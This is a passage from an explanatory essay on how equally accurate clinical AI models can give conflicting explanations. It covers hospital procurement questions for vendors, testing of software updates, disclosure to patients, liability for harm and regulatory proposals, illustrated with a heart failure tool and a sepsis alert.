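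Bensmail argues that explanation disagreement can undermine the arguments in safety cases because they trace a system's behaviour back to a trained model. An argument can't do this if the developer reports an average explanation that matches no single model. If the explanation belongs to one model but an undocumented setting determined which one, the argument can still describe that model correctly. It is unsound if it also claims that the explanation is typical of equally accurate models. Bensmail studied lists of genes and did not examine real safety cases, so how often such errors occur is unknown.

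The manufacturer of the heart failure tool might claim that doctors can safely follow a recommendation because the chart shows why the patient is at risk. To support this claim, the manufacturer would need to show that the leading factor usually stays the same when the model is refitted and, separately, that treating that factor helps patients. Evidence that the chart describes the model correctly would not support the claim.

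Writing the argument down could also help a regulator decide which devices to test. If removing the explanation would leave a gap in the argument, the explanation is a claimed function or a safety control. But the manufacturer writes the argument, so a reviewer would have to compare it with what staff actually do.

### What a hospital can check before buying

Even if a regulator has approved a model, someone at the hospital has to decide whether it suits local patients and staff. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for situations where responsibility for validating, monitoring or correcting a clinical AI system is unclear or exists only on paper. Agyei's cases include the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alert. Agyei proposes assigning responsibilities for a system's whole life, including the investigation of incidents.

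For either of the two tools, the review group could include a doctor and a nurse from the ward, an analyst who can test the model on the hospital's own patients, and a manager with the authority to switch it off. The group could ask the vendor:

1. What should staff use the explanation for, and what should they not use it for?
2. How many models did you fit, and did you see their explanations before choosing this one?
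3. How often do equally accurate refits name a different leading factor or recommend a different treatment?
4. Which inputs can stand in for one another, and how accurate is the model when they diverge?
5. Which explanation method and background patients do you use, and will they be the same at our hospital?
6. Will you tell us before an update changes the explanations, and can we keep the old version?

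The hospital should choose the patients for the vendor's demonstration, preferably at random, because a vendor could pick cases whose explanations look reasonable. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) warns that researchers often support explanation methods with a few reasonable-looking examples, which they may have hand-picked.

A vendor may refuse to answer some questions because the answers are trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement could help, although Dekker expects such agreements to become burdensome as hospitals use more AI. If the vendor of the heart failure tool still refuses to say how often refits change the recommendation, the hospital has good reason not to buy it. For the sepsis alert, the hospital could instead hide the chart and use only the predicted risk.

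After the purchase, the hospital could periodically check a random sample of cases, as Price recommends. For the heart failure tool, reviewers would look for treatments that doctors cannot justify without the chart.

### When an update changes the explanations

When a vendor reports that an update has not changed a model's performance, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same recent patients and compare the predicted risks, leading factors and recommendations. It should also generate each explanation twice, because some of the changes may come only from randomness in the explanation method.

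Suppose the hospital tests an updated version of the heart failure tool on 1,000 patients. The leading factor in the explanation changes for 300 of them, but the recommended treatment stays the same for 260 of those because both factors call for a diuretic. Specialists then need to review only the other 40. The hospital should keep using the old version during the review unless that version has a known fault. The specialists should not assume the old recommendations were right, since the new data may have corrected a mistake.

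For the sepsis alert, the hospital should first check whether the alarms still go off for the same patients. If they do, it can install the update and tell staff that the charts will look different. Without that warning, a nurse might mistake a change in the software for a change in the patient's condition.

Chou and colleagues recommend that firms keep dated versions of their models, so that anyone reviewing a disputed decision can use the version that was running at the time. A hospital would also need to save the patient's inputs, predicted risk and explanation, because the explanation method or background patients may change even if the model does not.

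### What to tell patients and who answers for harm

Patients do not need a description of every model the developer could have built. Dekker argues that people given detailed information about how an AI tool reached a decision will soon be unable to follow it. After a sepsis alert, a nurse can say that a computer estimated a raised risk of serious infection and that staff are checking for it. Telling the patient that lactate was the main factor adds little.

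A doctor using the heart failure tool should be able to justify the treatment from the patient's condition, such as signs of excess fluid. If the doctor knows that equally accurate versions of the tool recommend different treatments, and the examination does not settle the question, the doctor should tell the patient that the choice is uncertain. This uncertainty matters for consent just as any other serious doubt about the best treatment does.

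The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, has proposed a framework for sharing responsibility when clinical AI harms a patient. It gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). In the AMA's view, doctors should not have to protect patients from AI errors when they control little of the AI's development and deployment. The framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendor contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). These clauses can make a hospital or doctor cover the vendor's losses from a claim, so a hospital should read them before signing.

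Dividing responsibility as the AMA proposes makes sense for the heart failure tool, although the AMA's members have a stake in the outcome and courts need not follow its framework. Suppose a patient with excess fluid deteriorates after a transfusion that the tool recommended. The doctor should answer for not checking why haemoglobin was low, the developer for turning a feature attribution into a treatment recommendation, and the hospital for installing an update without comparing recommendations.

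A patient might struggle to win a claim based on explanation disagreement. The patient would probably have to show that the explanation influenced the treatment and that a careful developer or hospital would have found the problem. The second is hard to show while no rule or common practice calls for checking whether explanations disagree. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care, which defines reasonable medical practice, may change to account for AI. Disclosure could also shift some responsibility to hospitals, because it would be harder for a hospital to defend relying on recommendations it knew were unstable.

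### Models that hospitals build themselves

A hospital that builds its own model takes on the developer's responsibilities. Many US academic medical centres do this. Most consider their models exempt from FDA oversight, according to Weissman, an expert quoted by the health economics institute Penn LDI. But in its *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, UC San Diego complains that research ethics boards sometimes borrow FDA standards, so researchers may face stricter requirements than health-record vendors whose models do the same thing.

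Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that Congress create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. It would neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that three experts supported the plan. Gottlieb had earlier criticised the FDA's approach to decision support built into health records, an approach he thought could conflict with the original intent of the law (Craven, 2025, *Gottlieb*).

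A framework like Gottlieb's would be a good setting for trying out tests of explanation disagreement. The medical centre already has the data and code, so it can refit the model without negotiating over trade secrets, and it can observe how its own doctors use the explanations. The main difficulty is independence, because reviewers may work with the people who built the model. A second medical centre could choose the test patients, read the safety argument, and check whether the model still works where inputs are correlated differently.

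UC Health's *Better care at lower cost through patient-centered artificial intelligence regulatory sandboxes* (2026) proposes another option, a regulatory sandbox, which lets organisations try a product under supervision, usually with some of the normal rules relaxed. A hospital in a sandbox could randomly assign doctors to see explanations from different versions of the heart failure tool and measure whether they choose different treatments.

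Bergman, another expert quoted by Penn LDI, proposes a more centralised approach. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard. If that standard measured only predictive accuracy, two versions of the heart failure tool could both pass yet recommend opposite treatments for the same patient.
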